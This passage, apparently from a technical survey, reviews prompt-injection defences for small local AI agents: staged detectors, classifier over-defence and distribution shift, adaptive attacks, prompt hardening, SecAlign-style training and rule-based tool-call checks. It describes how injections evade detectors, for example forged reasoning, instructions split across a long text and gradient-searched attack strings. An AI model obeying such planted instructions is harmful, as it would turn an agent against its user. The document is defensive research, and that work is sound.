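One way to reduce the average delay is to send a text to an expensive detector only when a cheap one is unsure. If the cheap check takes *T*₁, the expensive one takes *T*₂, and a share *p* of texts needs both, the average is:

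average delay = *T*₁ + *p* × *T*₂

Diviqra's *DistilBERT Guard* is part of a two-stage system. An encoder checks every text in under 10 milliseconds, and about 20% of texts go on to a local Qwen3-1.7B judge that takes 1 to 4 seconds. The vendor reports these figures without naming the hardware. They imply an average of 0.21 to 0.81 seconds per text (0.01 + 0.2 × 1, and 0.01 + 0.2 × 4).

The average check time is a poor guide to the delays a user would notice. Four in five texts take a hundredth of a second to check, but the fifth takes at least a second. If an agent reads ten tool results in a task and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one slow check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Staging also saves no memory unless the device loads the judge only when needed, which adds further delay. If the fast detector is confident but wrong, the text never reaches the judge.

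SCOUT, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid such mistakes by predicting which detectors will be right about a particular text. Detectors have different strengths: in their test, a DeBERTa detector caught every attack that misused tools, while GPT-4o missed 21% of them. GPT-4o was much better at finding attacks hidden in long, complicated documents. SCOUT works as follows:

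1. It finds similar texts in a bank of 400 examples on which every detector has already run.
2. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model reads how each detector did on those examples and predicts whether it will be right this time, and how long it will take.
3. The small detectors that it expects to be right run in parallel and vote. Detectors with better records carry more weight.
4. If the vote is decisive enough, it stands. Otherwise GPT-4o judges the text, unless the prediction is that GPT-4o will be wrong.

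Suppose three detectors vote with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the last labels the text harmless. The weighted vote for "attack" is 1.6 out of 2.0, or 80%. This is below the main threshold of 87.5%, so the text goes to GPT-4o. With a threshold of 75%, the vote would be enough to classify the text as an attack. If no small detector is predicted to be right, the text goes directly to GPT-4o.

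On 450 test requests, SCOUT missed fewer attacks than GPT-4o alone (6.3% compared with 11.8%) but wrongly flagged more harmless requests (7.2% compared with 2.1%). SCOUT's prediction took 0.025 seconds per request, the small detectors took about 0.062 and GPT-4o took 1.457. With 56.9% of requests going to GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues calculate an average of 0.88 seconds, 40% less than for GPT-4o alone. Their formula leaves out the small detectors' time on requests that also go to GPT-4o, but including it would add at most about 0.035 seconds, so the saving would still be about 37%.

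These results don't show that SCOUT could run on a small device. The test used an A100 GPU and an online judge, and one of the "small" detectors needs its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The prediction step would also be slow without a server, because Qwen3-4B writes about 110 tokens for each of eight detectors, or about 880 per request. Liao and colleagues measured 8 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi with a smaller model. At that speed, writing the predictions one after another would take nearly two minutes.

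A simpler version looks more practical. When Zhang and colleagues removed the predictor and sent only uncertain votes to GPT-4o, the system missed 9.0% of attacks and took 29% less time than GPT-4o alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining detectors, and a device could combine a few that fit in its memory. A judge as good as GPT-4o would still have to run elsewhere.

### What the detector reads and what happens after a flag

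A detector that reads only a tool result has to judge it by its wording. If the detector also receives the user's request, it can check whether an instruction fits the task. An instruction to pay an account is normal in a bill the user asked the agent to pay, but suspicious in a restaurant review. PromptArmor's judge can make this comparison, and SCOUT's input includes both the user's goal and the developer's policy. DeFuse checks only the retrieved text.

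Detectors also need to check text when it first arrives. In the delayed attacks that Szczepaniak and colleagues studied, the hostile instruction enters the conversation history but does nothing until the user sends a later message. A detector that checks only the newest message would miss the instruction at that point.

When a detector flags text, the simplest response is to block the text or stop the run. This is safe when the detector is right, but every false alarm leaves the user's task unfinished, as Debenedetti and colleagues found when their detector aborted runs in AgentDojo. Removing only the injection can let the agent finish the task. With o4-mini as PromptArmor's judge, the agent completed 76.4% of attacked tasks, compared with 64.3% without a defence.

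Removing an injection requires locating it. An encoder usually gives one score for everything it reads, so the harness can discard the whole text but not a particular sentence. DeFuse narrows the location to a 15-word window, though an injection may extend beyond it. PromptArmor's judge identifies the exact words, but if it paraphrases them, the code may not find them in the original.

The harness can also ask the user. *Iniz Agent Guard* chooses whether to let the text through, pause the agents, isolate a file or request confirmation. Only two of its 942 test examples called for confirmation, so its accuracy on such cases is essentially unknown. The least disruptive response is to log the flag and let the agent continue. This can't prevent an attack, but it lets an owner test a detector on real email before letting it block anything.

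## What do small detectors miss, and what do they block by mistake?

A small detector usually does well on text that resembles its training examples, and often badly on other text. It misses unfamiliar kinds of attack and blocks harmless messages that share words or layout with attacks. Developers can overlook both problems if they test the detector only on examples from the collections they trained it on.

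### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Over-defence means blocking harmless text because it resembles an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures it with 1,472 harmless English prompts about security, system prompts and model behaviour. Shire and Kim wrote 600 of these for the test and chose the other 872 by topic from three public collections. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 and disagreed about only one.

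Shire and Kim then trained three detectors: a word-based classifier and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 on held-out data | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Outside security-related prompts flagged | Lowest share of outside prompts flagged with F1 of at least 0.95 |
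|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 22.6% |

DeBERTa scores almost perfectly on the held-out data but blocks nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts from outside sources. Raising the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text, reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range and found none, for any of the three detectors, that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and flagged at most 10% of the outside prompts (last column).

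In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the harmless security-related prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, and most of the rest a probability below 0.1. Raising the threshold slightly therefore wouldn't stop the detector from blocking the high-scoring prompts.

In the word-based classifier, words such as "tool", "internal", "system" and "disregard" strongly raise the score. A request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking scored 0.85. Sentence form matters too. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of outside prompts that explicitly instructed the model, for example to play a role, compared with 24.7% of the others.

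To reduce false positives, Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa on 419 more harmless examples of this kind. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but barely changed on the outside prompts, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested the new version only on in-house examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Training examples that match the outside prompts more closely might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

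The test deliberately concentrates difficult text, so these rates do not predict results for an ordinary mailbox. ProtectAI's ready-made detector did better than the three trained ones on the outside prompts, flagging 8.3% of them, but it missed 14% of the attacks in the main test. The layout of tool results could still cause false alarms for an agent. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in JSON, which many tools use for their output, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them.

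### Attacks from unfamiliar sources

Distribution shift means that the text a detector checks in use differs from its training text. A random split hides this problem because it puts examples from the same collection in both the training and test sets. With a random split, orel12's edge-guard caught 99.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. orel12 then left out one collection at a time, retrained the detector on the rest and tested it on the missing one. Detection fell to 61.7% on average and to 16.0% on the hardest collection. According to orel12, the public collections overlap heavily, so the random split partly tested what the detector had memorised.

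In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran the same kind of test on linear probes, small classifiers that use a language model's activations. The test used about 105,000 texts from 18 collections. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when Fomin held out whole collections. For Qwen-3.5-2B, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829. The two smallest of the four models had the largest drops, but both were Qwen models, so the cause could be model family rather than size.

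This is partly because a probe can learn to recognise the collection a text came from instead of the attack. Eleven of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising one of these was enough to classify its texts correctly. A separate classifier identified a text's collection from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time.

The Enron collection contains real company emails, all of them harmless. A probe trained on other Enron messages wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails, while a probe trained without any Enron mail wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two tests used different samples of the mail, but a gap this large is a good reason to test a personal assistant's detector on its owner's messages.

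Results from one model don't carry over to another. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in tool results, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Neither probe had been trained on that collection. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data, and the best improved average performance by 0.7 percentage points.

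### A blind spot that several detectors share

A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compared three encoders with a judge running on Qwen2.5-7B. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept it fixed for every other test. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. Jailbreak prompts are written to make a model ignore its safety rules.

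| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Direct injections | Harmful content planted in a document | Hijacking instructions in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 13.6% | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 8.3% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 8.1% | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

All four detectors did best on jailbreak prompts and worst on hijacking instructions. The hijacking instructions changed how the model answered, for example by making it reply in another language, but contained nothing that sounded dangerous. In a follow-up experiment, Biswas found that Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful wording. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone, but only 0.07 when an ordinary document surrounded them. This is a problem for a mail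 assistant, since a request to forward a code can look like normal office correspondence.

Biswas also tested the document attacks on two small models, which were asked to summarise the documents with no other defence. About 41% of the attacks worked on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Qwen2.5-3B. The two larger encoders would have missed 53% to 68% of the successful attacks, and the attacks they missed were about as effective as those they caught.

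All the attacks on documents came from one benchmark, and the models had no tools, so these results don't show how often the same detectors would miss an attempt to send mail or move money. Biswas stresses that the detectors gave the attacks they missed, on average, a more than 99% probability of being harmless, but the low thresholds partly guarantee this result. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so it could miss an attack only if it gave the text at least a 99.6% probability of being harmless.

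AUC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. On the hijacking instructions, it was 0.42 for ProtectAI's detector, 0.63 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.91 for the judge. The judge usually ranked these attacks above harmless documents, so a different threshold would improve its results a lot. ProtectAI's detector ranked them slightly worse than chance, so changing its threshold would help little.

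A second detector adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the first. ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69.3% of the hijacking instructions. Together they would miss 48% if their errors were independent (0.693 × 0.693), but still 69.3% if they missed exactly the same attacks. Combining detectors helped in Zhang and colleagues' test of SCOUT because the detectors had different strengths. An owner choosing a pair should therefore check which attacks each one misses, because two detectors with good average scores can share the same weakness.

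### Why published scores for Prompt Guard 2 disagree

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a common point of comparison, and its published results range from excellent to nearly useless.

| Source | Attacks tested | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Jailbreak prompts | 99.0% | 16.6% of prompts |
| Biswas | Hijacking instructions in documents | 30.7% | 14.5% of documents |
| Shire and Kim | Six types of injection | 36.9% | 15.2% of security-related prompts |
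| Fomin | Indirect injections | 37.3% | 0.4% of harmless texts |
| Addagada | Benchmarks made up mainly of injections | Close to 100% | 96% of agent prompts |

The type of attack accounts for much of the spread. Biswas's two rows use the same model and threshold but differ by 68 percentage points. Prompt Guard 2 will look strong on a test that consists mostly of jailbreaks and weak on a test of instructions hidden in documents.

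The threshold also matters. Shire and Kim used the default of 0.5, and Biswas used 0.004. At the default, Prompt Guard 2 detected only 36.9% of attacks in the main test. This rate and its F1 of 0.539 together imply that more than 99% of its alarms were correct, so it rarely raised a false alarm on ordinary prompts. Biswas's lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags about one harmless document in seven.

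Some publications don't report a detection rate. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) instead lists an AUC of 0.998 for English jailbreaks, taken from Meta's description of its model, and an F1 of 0.59 from another team's test. Both figures can be right, because AUC measures only how well the detector ranks texts, while F1 depends on where the threshold falls in that ranking. Biswas's AUC for jailbreaks was 0.993, close to Meta's figure.

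Addagada's finding that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of 208 harmless agent prompts is harder to reconcile with the other rows. In the other tests, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no more than about a third of any set of harmless texts. The difference could be real, because none of those tests used the same prompts, but Addagada also developed a competing detector, Semalith, which flagged none of the 208. The 96% figure needs independent confirmation before anyone rejects Prompt Guard 2 because of it.

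A single published score is little use to an owner without the type of attack, the threshold and the kind of harmless text in the test. The second Biswas row is the closest to a mail assistant's situation because it covers instructions inside emails and other documents.

### Long, disguised and non-English text

A detector with a short reading window can process a long text by splitting it into pieces, but it misses an attack if no single piece looks suspicious. Neves and colleagues describe another team's test in which an instruction was spread through a long text. In one arrangement, every such attack got past Prompt Guard 2, which reads up to 512 tokens at once. Each piece contained too little of the instruction to raise an alarm, but the agent's model read all the pieces together and could reassemble the instruction. A harness can reduce this risk by limiting how much untrusted text reaches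 the agent, although this makes long documents harder to use.

Disguised spelling is less of a problem for detectors trained on it. Shire and Kim's two encoders caught about 99% of 405 attacks with altered or invisible characters, but their training data contained the same kinds of disguise. ProtectAI's detector caught 90.6% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4%. Prompt Guard 2 did only slightly better on the main test, at 36.9%, so disguise explains little of its weakness.

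A probe's ability to detect disguised attacks depends heavily on which layer it reads. Wen and colleagues found that a probe on the first layer of Qwen3-4B caught 13.3% of attacks in which digits replaced letters. A probe on layer 24 caught all of them, as well as all the attacks in four other disguises. Early layers mostly represent a text's spelling, while later ones are closer to representing its meaning. These disguises were already known, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch a new one.

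There is much less evidence about languages other than English. PIDS-Bench contains only English prompts, Semalith supports only English, and edge-guard's training data is mostly English. Their detection rates are therefore not a reliable guide to how well a detector would protect a Finnish or Arabic mailbox. Neves and colleagues included attacks in several languages when they trained their own small detector, GuardNet. This is sensible because an agent may well understand more languages than its detector does, and an attacker could write in one that the detector doesn't understand. Owners need to test a detector on attacks and harmless messages in every language they receive before letting it block anything.

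### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of these tests used fixed attacks. Wen and colleagues also tested their layer-24 probe against an adaptive attack, an automated search with full access to the model and the probe. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probe's detection rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the altered attacks still worked on the agent's model.

Full access is a strong but plausible assumption for a local agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model or a public detector and practise attacks on a private copy for as long as they like, without contacting the victim. A device can't easily prevent this by limiting attempts, because they happen elsewhere.

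Using two different kinds of detector offers some protection. The attacks that Wen and colleagues tuned against the probe reduced a ProtectAI text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60.0%. When Biswas added text meant to make the judge classify an attack as safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but the larger Prompt Guard 2's fell from 56% to 4% because the added text itself looked like an attack. Neither experiment targeted both detectors at once, as an attacker who knew about both would.

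### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector with few errors can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that an agent reads 200 tool results a day and that one in 10,000 is hostile. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose also that the detector catches 61.7% of attacks, as edge-guard did on unfamiliar collections, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. If *r* is the share of results that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

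share of alarms that are real = *d* × *r* / (*d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

With these numbers, 0.6% of alarms are real. The owner sees about two false alarms a day and a real one about every 81 days. Over a year, the agent faces about seven attacks, and the detector misses three of them.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
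| 61.7% | 1% | 730 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 1% | 730 | 1.0% |
| 61.7% | 0.1% | 73 | 5.8% |
| 61.7% | 0.01% | 7 | 38% |

Cutting false positives a hundredfold would make alarms far more useful, whereas catching every attack would barely help. Over-defence, or flagging harmless text, is therefore a serious weakness. On 433 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, edge-guard's false positive rate was 35.1% at the same threshold. If all of the agent's tool results were like these prompts, the owner would get 70 false alarms a day.

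Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for their own detectors. With one attack per 1,000 texts, only 7.0% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct, despite its F1 of 0.988. The true rate of attacks on personal agents could be higher or lower than either example assumes, and an attacker can raise it by sending more mail. False alarms are also likely to come repeatedly from the same sources. For example, a security newsletter that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again with the next issue.

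Defenders can reasonably argue that a filter that takes little compute is worth running even if it misses some attacks. Many real attacks are crude, including nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. In Biswas's test, the two larger encoders would have stopped roughly a third to a half of the attacks that worked on the small models. But ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of the harmless documents, so an owner who let it block text at that threshold would soon switch it off.

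A detector's output is useful even when nobody acts on it immediately. Wen and colleagues describe their probe as a complementary signal, not a standalone defence. Two false alarms a day are annoying as pop-up questions but hardly matter as log entries, and the log becomes more informative once something has gone wrong. If the owner knows that one of a day's 200 tool results was hostile, the detector in the example will have flagged about two harmless results and, with a probability of 61.7%, the hostile one. Roughly one flag in four would then be correct, compared with one in 160 on an ordinary day. The flags are a good place to start looking, although there is a 38% chance that the hostile result is not among them.

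## Can a small model learn to ignore instructions in the data it reads?

Training can teach a small model to ignore most injections of familiar kinds without adding computation to each task, but injections tailored to the trained model still succeed fairly often. Changing only the prompt is easier, but its effect ranges from almost nothing to preventing most attacks, depending on the model and the wording.

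### Why a model takes data for instructions

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model internally identifies who is speaking mostly by the style of the text, rather than by its label as the user's or a tool's. A model can therefore give text on a web page the same authority as a user's request if it is written like one.

They tested this with role probes, which are linear probes that estimate from a model's activations which role it assigns to a text. They trained the probes on the same web texts under five different role labels, so that only the label varied. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. Across the four models tested, the average probability for "user" was still 76% to 88%, and for "tool" it was never more than 20%, which suggests that the label did not determine the role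 the models assigned.

In another experiment, an agent was asked to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a secret file. Ye and colleagues put the command inside 212 different wordings, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest "user" probabilities and 70% of the time when it had the highest. Role confusion therefore predicts obedience well, although a wording might also make the command more persuasive for other reasons.

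Injections that imitated the model's own reasoning worked even on models that resisted ordinary injections. In the same kind of upload task, a standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model. In a separate chat test, rewriting the forged reasoning in a different style without changing its argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

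Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, which fails when the wording is new. Recognising that the text came from a tool would work for any wording. The researchers probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their results are indirect evidence about small ones.

### Changing the prompt

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to make the origin of untrusted text more obvious to a model. The harness can put delimiters around the text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. Encoding is a doubtful choice for a small model, which may be unable to read the encoded text.

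Marking may protect a model more by disrupting the text of an attack than by labelling it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a version that inserts a warning marker after every eight characters of an email worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the attack. This version would probably be weak against attacks in some languages.

AgentDojo includes four defences. The first is a delimiter version of spotlighting. The second repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that it is the latest instruction in the context. With the third, the tool filter, the model chooses which tools the request needs before it reads any untrusted data, and the harness hides the rest. The fourth is a prompt injection detector. Xu and colleagues ran all four on eight models, seven of them small and one with 32 billion parameters.

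| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 7,432 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 37.4% | 1,258 (16.9%) | 32,500 |
| Spotlighting | 43.7% | 36.7% | 1,229 (16.5%) | 30,000 |
| Repeated request | 47.6% | 40.3% | 969 (13.0%) | 83,100 |
| Tool filter | 32.7% | 31.2% | 226 (3.0%) | 11,100 |
| Detector | 26.7% | 19.5% | 224 (3.0%) | 23,000 |

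Spotlighting prevented only 29 of the 1,258 successful attacks. Repeating the request prevented 23% of them without reducing utility, but it used two and a half times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The request is short, so most of the increase presumably came from extra model calls. At the Raspberry Pi's reading speed, the 83,100 tokens used with this defence would take about nine minutes, compared with three and a half for the undefended agent.

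The tool filter did much better, preventing 82% of the attacks with a third of the tokens. Some of the drop in successful attacks could come from the agent completing fewer tasks overall. However, attack success divided by benign utility also fell, from 0.36 to 0.09, so this doesn't explain most of the drop. The filter can't help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. It also works poorly for context-dependent tasks, where the model may not know which tools it needs until it has read the data.

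*INFUSE* found much larger effects from written instructions. Its "instructional hardening" puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats this rule after every command's output. A second method encloses each output in markers that name its source and adds a warning not to obey the output. A third has the agent's own model paraphrase each output as neutral facts, which takes an extra model call each time. The other two defences are general safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters.

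| Defence | Mean attack success over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% |
| Source markers with a warning | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Only two of the five models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, are small by the definition used here. With instructional hardening, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 1.4% of the time. Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points with hardening and by 18.3 with source markers. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of the other models.

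These figures come from up to ten tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them, and not every defence ran on the same tasks. The language model that judged the runs also missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that people had identified in a sample chosen partly for difficult cases. The ranking of the defences is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

Markers worked much better in INFUSE than in AgentDojo, possibly because the models and tasks differed and INFUSE added a warning after every output. The attack text may also matter. AgentDojo's standard injection is written as a message from the user, and role confusion should make such wording effective despite a tool label. Neither study tested this explanation.

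In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of tags and security instructions that developers could add to any agent's prompt. They acknowledge that such defences depend on the model's own reasoning, so their protection is hard to keep consistent across models. The INFUSE results support that concern.

### Running the task a second time

Other defences rerun the task with the user's request hidden or the tool results altered, compare the agent's behaviour in the two runs, and flag tool calls that depend on injected content. Xu and colleagues list MELON, AgentSentry and AttriGuard in this group. In the mailbox example, an agent that still tries to forward the security code when it can't see the user's request must be following an instruction in the mail.

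If a task takes *n* model calls and each rerun takes the same number, *k* reruns bring the total to (*k* + 1) × *n* calls. For the eight models in the AgentDojo comparison, one rerun would raise the average from 32,500 tokens to 65,000, or about seven minutes of reading on the Pi. That is less than the 83,100 tokens used when the harness repeated the request, so a prompt method does not always use fewer tokens than rerunning the task.

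This approach also works poorly for context-dependent tasks such as paying a bill, where the correct action depends on the data. A comparison that flags every such action would block the user's own task.

### Training with a good and a bad answer

Training happens once and adds no work at run time. *StruQ* (2024) introduced a format that separates the request from the data in the input, and fine-tuned models to answer only the request. It reported security against a wide class of injections written by people, and improved resistance to those found by automated search.

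*SecAlign* (2024) built on this by training with two answers to each example, one to imitate and one to avoid. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example along these lines:

- **Request:** provide a recipe for the dish named in the data.
- **Data:** the word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga.
- **Preferred answer:** an omelette recipe.
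- **Rejected answer:** an account of the origins of yoga.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For each example, it minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives the same answer, and *β* controls how strongly the comparison counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to 0.22 (with *β* set to 1 for illustration).

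The loss rewards any rule that separates the two answers, even a wrong one. SecAlign had always put the injection at the end of the data, so when Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's first step is often the user's request. Benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one case, the model answered a request to adjust a rent payment with an empty message.

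Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It places about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data, and it has the original model write both answers, so that training doesn't also teach another model's style. With both changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of benign AgentDojo tasks, compared with 15.5% with only the model-written answers and 59.8% with no defence. The improvement over no defence is specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call.

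The trained model can still process instructions as data. When Chen and colleagues asked the 70B version to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

### Results on small models and against adaptive attacks

The table shows attack success on two small models before and after Meta-SecAlign training. SEP and AlpacaFarm test instruction following without tools, while the other three involve agents or tool results.

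| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SEP | 97.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | InjecAgent | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | AgentDojo | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | INFUSE, 20 attacks | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaFarm, adaptive attack | 87.0% | 20.7% |

The training barely reduced Qwen3-4B's usefulness, as its benign utility on AgentDojo fell only from 43.3% to 42.3%. The AgentDojo security result is weaker evidence than it looks, because attacks rarely succeeded even before the training. In Xu and colleagues' test, attacks on the same version of Qwen3-4B succeeded about five times as often. The two setups clearly differed, and the training might not reduce attacks by the same amount in Xu and colleagues' setup.

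INFUSE tests whether the training carries over to new kinds of task, because its agents work in a terminal and the training included no terminal tasks. The training cut successful attacks on the 8B model by more than half, though about one attack in nine still worked. The model had therefore learned something more general than its training examples.

The adaptive attack in the last row, called GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for a string of text that makes it follow the injection, so the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. On the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, fixed attacks from AlpacaFarm succeeded 0.5% of the time and GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. The trained 8B model resisted GCG better, but one in five attacks still succeeded.

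The early claims for these methods therefore apply to the attacks of their time. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved and that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including newer ones based on search and reinforcement learning. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that defences learn familiar patterns, but the transfer to INFUSE shows that those patterns can be fairly broad. Running role probes before and after training could show whether the model had become better at recognising where text came from.

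### Training for a single task

Jatmo instead starts with a base model, which has not had the usual training in following instructions, and fine-tunes it for one task. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* tested this approach on models that summarised three product reviews at a time. The training set had 1,500 examples and contained no explicit instructions.

An automated system called HouYi then combined and varied hostile texts. One set was meant to make the model add a particular word to its summary, and the other to make it give the current date. Each model faced 72 attacks of each kind.

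| Model | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) | Added the word | Gave the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |

The small models followed injected instructions far less often than GPT-3.5, but the comparison overstates what Jatmo achieved. GPT-3.5 differs from them in size and developer as well as training, and the study included no instruction-trained versions of the small models. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which favours it on the overlap score. The small models scored low, so some attacks may have failed because the models were too weak to carry them out.

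Some injected instructions worked even though the models had never been trained to follow instructions. Base models learn from web pages that include tutorials and programming questions, and words such as "python" could make them write code instead of the summary. Attacks in other languages sometimes worked too.

A model that can only summarise reviews can't run a general assistant, which has to follow new requests and choose tools. Jatmo seems better suited to a fixed component, such as a program that summarises incoming mail but can't send any.

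### What a device owner can apply

An owner who can edit the harness can add INFUSE's instructions to any model. The reminder is about 20 tokens long, so the Pi would take roughly 0.1 seconds to read it after each tool result. The tool filter is also worth trying if the tools needed are clear from most requests. Both need testing on the owner's own tasks, because some models lose a lot of utility.

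The owner can also download a model that someone else has trained, such as the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign released by Chen and colleagues. Its weights would take up about 4 GB at 4 bits each. It is based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest agents in Xu and colleagues' test, and the training is not designed to add abilities that the base model lacks. The training code is also public, so an owner with a suitable GPU could apply the same training to a stronger small model.

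A downloaded model protects the agent only if the harness puts every tool result in the separate part of the input that the model was trained to treat as data. If the harness pastes an email into the user's message instead, the model hasn't been trained to ignore the instructions inside. The training also doesn't determine which instructions the model should follow when the user wants the agent to work through a list of tasks in a file.

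The strength of Meta-SecAlign's protection can be adjusted without retraining. The model was trained with LoRA, a technique that stores the effects of training as a small set of additions to the original weights. Scaling these additions down moves the model back towards its undefended behaviour. In tests on the 70B model, stronger settings reduced attack success with only a small loss of utility.

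Compressing a trained model to 4 bits could also weaken its protection, because compression rounds every weight and some of the changes made in training may be smaller than the rounding step. INFUSE ran its open models at 16 bits, and none of the results above compares a trained model before and after compression, so they don't show whether the protection survives. An owner can check by running the same harmless and attacked tasks on both the compressed model and the 16-bit model, which may need a larger computer.

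## Can code decide which actions a small agent may take?

Even a model trained to ignore injections follows some of them, but code in the harness can check each tool call against a set of rules and refuse any call that breaks them. Getting the right rules for each task is harder. Several systems have the agent's own model write them, but small models often write programs that don't run or rules that let attacks through. A recent alternative, CapLite, takes its rules from the tool descriptions and the user's request. No attack succeeded against it in its developers' tests, but it completed only about half as many benign tasks as an undefended agent.

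### Checking the call instead of the text

Code can check a tool call far more reliably than an email, because a tool call has a fixed structure. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Checking those calls therefore covers every action, however the attacker worded the injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 40 euros to account A-1001 and copy the invoice number from a file into the payment message. The invoice number is 5512, but an attacker has added a line to the file saying that the supplier now uses account B-2002. A detector would have to recognise that line as hostile, which is difficult because companies do change banks. If the agent tries to pay B-2002, code only has to compare that account with A-1001, the one the user gave.

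The simplest rules are fixed ones that a person writes in advance. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that checks each call against limits on tools, recipients, file paths and web addresses. The agent has no credentials to read or change these rules. On AgentDojo's banking suite, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Seven calls are too few to establish a reliable blocking rate. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, so checks of this kind take almost no time.

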